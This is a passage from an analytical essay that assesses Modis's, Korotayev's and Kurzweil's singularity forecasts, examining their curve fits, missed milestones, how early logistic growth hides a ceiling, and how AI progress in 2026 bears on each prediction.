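| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The original article put the first three logistic dates at 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis later counted from the Internet milestone in 1995 instead of from 2000, which made the dates about five years earlier.

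Milestones would soon have been five days apart on the exponential curve, but on the logistic curve the gaps grow again, because its second half mirrors its first. Modis extended the logistic curve to its end and concluded that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to go. This symmetry comes from the formula he chose, and none of the data covers the second half of the curve.

### How the forecasts fared

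In a 2020 update, Modis noted that none of the milestones the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. He thought the milestone the logistic predicted for 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which first appeared in 2022, raises the count of missed milestones to five. It acknowledges many small advances since the 1990s, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

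If one accepts that judgment, the exponential forecast failed. Modis had pointed out in 2012 that it required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. But forecasts other than the logistic also fit a quarter of a century without a milestone. Someone who expected the next gap to be as long as the last one would also have predicted no milestone before 2040.

Three years later, his *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone after all, comparable to the Internet. This makes the gap after the Internet 28 years, which can be compared with the gap each rule implied.

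| Rule | Gap after 1995 | Date of next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 13 years | 2008 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 17 years | 2012 |
| Modis's logistic | 38 years | 2033 |
| Same gap as the previous one | 45 years | 2040 |
| Date Modis chose for AI | 28 years | 2023 |

The logistic came closest. The gap it predicted was about a third too long, while the other rules were off by a factor of 1.6 or more. Modis also deserves credit for naming AI as a candidate almost three years before ChatGPT, though he named three other fields too.

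In the 2002 fit, complexity grew fastest around 1990. In the new fits, which include AI as a milestone, it grows fastest about seven-tenths of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015, and the total complexity the curve can ever reach is more than a third higher. Modis can still conclude that humanity is living at the peak of growth because the peak moved 25 years later. He also revised the rest of his list, so AI may not account for the whole change, but he says the early milestones hardly affect the fit.

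The next milestone is now due around 2050, followed by one between 2085 and 2092. In 2026, Modis repeats the 2050 date and suggests that this milestone could combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. It should add less complexity than AI but more than the 1950 milestone. He is more cautious than before, calling the method a "heuristic indicator" and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

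### When the forecaster keeps the score

Whether Modis's forecasts come true depends on his own later judgment of what has happened, unlike an eclipse forecast, which anyone can check by looking at the sky. He chooses which events are important enough to include, which of them to combine and which year to assign. He dates a milestone from when society starts to feel its effects significantly, which for AI could mean 2012, 2023 or some year still to come.

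A more generous judge could have counted the exponential forecast as successful, because three developments came close to its predicted dates of 2008, 2015 and 2018. The smartphone arrived in 2007, CRISPR gene editing spread through laboratories in the years before 2015, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Most historians would probably not rank these with nuclear energy, but no rule written in 2002 excludes them. Modis's own judgments can also change. In 2012 he doubted that Facebook belonged on the list, but in 2026 his newest milestone includes social media.

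Modis did seek outside input for the 2025 article, emailing more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Four scientists and engineers, two of them laureates, looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions. Another 25 of the 128 events came from ChatGPT, and Modis checked and edited them. A language model trained on existing histories will tend to repeat the events they emphasize, so its suggestions are little independent evidence of which events matter, least of all of whether AI belongs on the list.

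Adding AI in 2023 to the canonical milestones also moves the singularity date, *t*\*, of the best-fitting simple hyperbola from the late 2020s to about 2043, with a 95 per cent range from 2028 to 2063. Some movement is unavoidable because *t*\* must be later than the newest milestone. As long as history continues without a singularity, each new milestone pushes the date later.

The forecast for 2050 would be a real test only if Modis said now how important an event must be, who will judge it and how far from 2050 it may fall. The list of fields, "bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing", is so broad that something impressive will almost certainly happen in at least one of them around that time.

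### Why early growth hides the ceiling

Modis prefers the logistic on the general principle that nothing grows exponentially for ever. LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* agrees, but adds that the early part of a logistic curve is indistinguishable from an exponential. This makes the principle hard to use, because it implies a ceiling but gives no way to work out how high it is.

The formula shows why. A logistic curve with ceiling *M*, midpoint *t*₀ and growth rate *a* is

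*X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost exactly

*X* = (*M*e^(−*at*₀)) e^(*at*)

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only inside the first bracket, where they combine into a single number. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that number unchanged, so early data fit the original and altered curves equally well. The table shows an exponential and two logistic curves that all start at 1 and at first roughly double every year.

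| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

When a logistic curve has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). The difference is 11 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling and 100 per cent at the midpoint. The milestone gaps typically differ from their fitted curve by about 20 per cent, so a bend would be hard to see until growth had reached at least a sixth of its ceiling.

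A forecaster can be right that a curve must bend at some point and still easily put the ceiling too low, as Modis did in a 2012 chapter. He wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. His newest example, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion, while Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about thirty times as many.

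Modis's milestone curve has a similar weakness. He claims that the curve has reached its midpoint, where the bend should be visible, but his evidence is one or two recent gaps between milestones.

### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev fitted the hyperbola and found singularity dates of 2027 and 2029. He interprets them as a sign that the acceleration is about to end and give way to a long slowdown, rather than to explosive growth.

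His main reason is the history of population. Von Foerster's curve had almost the same singularity date, and population departed from it in the early 1970s when growth slowed, without any dramatic event. Korotayev puts the turning point at 1973 and believes the pace of technology and the economy has also been slowing. He cites Huebner's count of innovations and the work of the physicist David LePoire, who blames costlier energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the rising cost of protecting the environment. Grinchenko also regards the years since 1981 as a period of slowing.

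*Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* suggests that slower change after such a turning point might reduce stress on people and organizations, because equipment would become obsolete less quickly and there would be more time to test new technology before using it.

This interpretation avoids the absurd prediction of infinitely many milestones, but it does not follow from the fit. A hyperbola must stop fitting the data before its singularity date, and the equation does not show what happens next. The rate of milestones could fall, stay constant at a high level, or collapse along with civilization. Population growth, for example, slowed because birth rates fell, but that cause applies to machines only if progress depends on the number of people.

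The range 2027 to 2029 also makes the timing look more exact than it is. Population growth began to slow more than fifty years before its singularity date, and Korotayev thinks the wider slowdown began decades before its own. If so, nothing special has to happen around 2029, which is only when the old curve would have ended.

The recent milestones partly support this view. On Modis's dates, the gaps after 1950 and 1995 were both longer than Korotayev's hyperbolic equation predicts. But each gap was still shorter than the one before, so the milestones were still speeding up, though more slowly than predicted.

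### Kurzweil's own dates

Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045 do not come from any of these curves. For 2029, he estimated the computation needed to recreate the functions of a human brain, asked when computers would be powerful and cheap enough, and argued that brain research would supply the software in time. His range was 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the higher figure to be cautious. By the 2040s, he expected computers billions of times more powerful than this. Korotayev's fit also gives 2029, but the match is therefore a coincidence. It is not a striking one, because the fit allows any date within about half a century.

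He has kept both dates. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said he was "sticking with" 2045 and that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he later told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that people might become convinced of human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, but he still predicted 2029. Diamandis's newsletter, Metatrends, repeated the two dates in 2026 in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*.

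TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that his standard for 2029 is a system that matches experts in every field at once, and that his evidence is a 75-quadrillion-fold increase in computation per dollar since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. He told Science Friday that the increase forms "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". In 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards, which would mean the growth rate itself was rising, but his latest description no longer includes this.

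Critics such as the economist John Quiggin see Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's argument. Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, is a repost of his 2005 review of the book. Its subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is supposedly always 20 years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil in one respect, because he has not postponed his Singularity. It was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away in 2026.

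### What the AI of 2026 changes

In the four years to late 2026, the leading AI models went from completing software tasks that take a person half a minute to completing ones that take 16 hours or more, and AI now speeds up the research that produces its successors. Of the forecasts above, this progress bears most directly on Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which now looks realistic and might prove late.

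It gives much less support to the milestone curves. Modis's exponential predicted five turning points by 2021, and progress after that year can't count toward them. Korotayev's equation for the canonical milestones requires about one turning point a year at the end of 2026, each as important as the Internet. Counting every major advance in AI separately might produce that many, but each of the older milestones combines far more than a single advance.

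Modis counts all AI progress under his 2023 milestone, so more capable models would not change his logistic curve unless he recognized another milestone. AI's effects on other fields would challenge it more. If automated research led to a breakthrough as important as nuclear energy in the early 2030s, the gap between milestones would be about ten years instead of 27, and his claim that complexity has peaked would be very hard to defend.

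Korotayev wrote in 2018 that there was no reason to expect technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude around the singularity date. The world economy has not accelerated that much so far, but at least one major technology, AI, is speeding up in the years when he expected a general slowdown. This weakens his interpretation but doesn't support the hyperbola, because AI's acceleration has its own causes, mainly the money companies spend on chips and better training methods.

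The same causes complicate Kurzweil's success. Computation per dollar has fallen far behind the formula in his book. He also expected researchers to copy the brain region by region, but the leading models were not built that way. Companies made up for the shortfall with much larger budgets and methods that learn from huge amounts of text. If machines match human experts by 2029, his date will have been right even though the curve he based it on was too steep.
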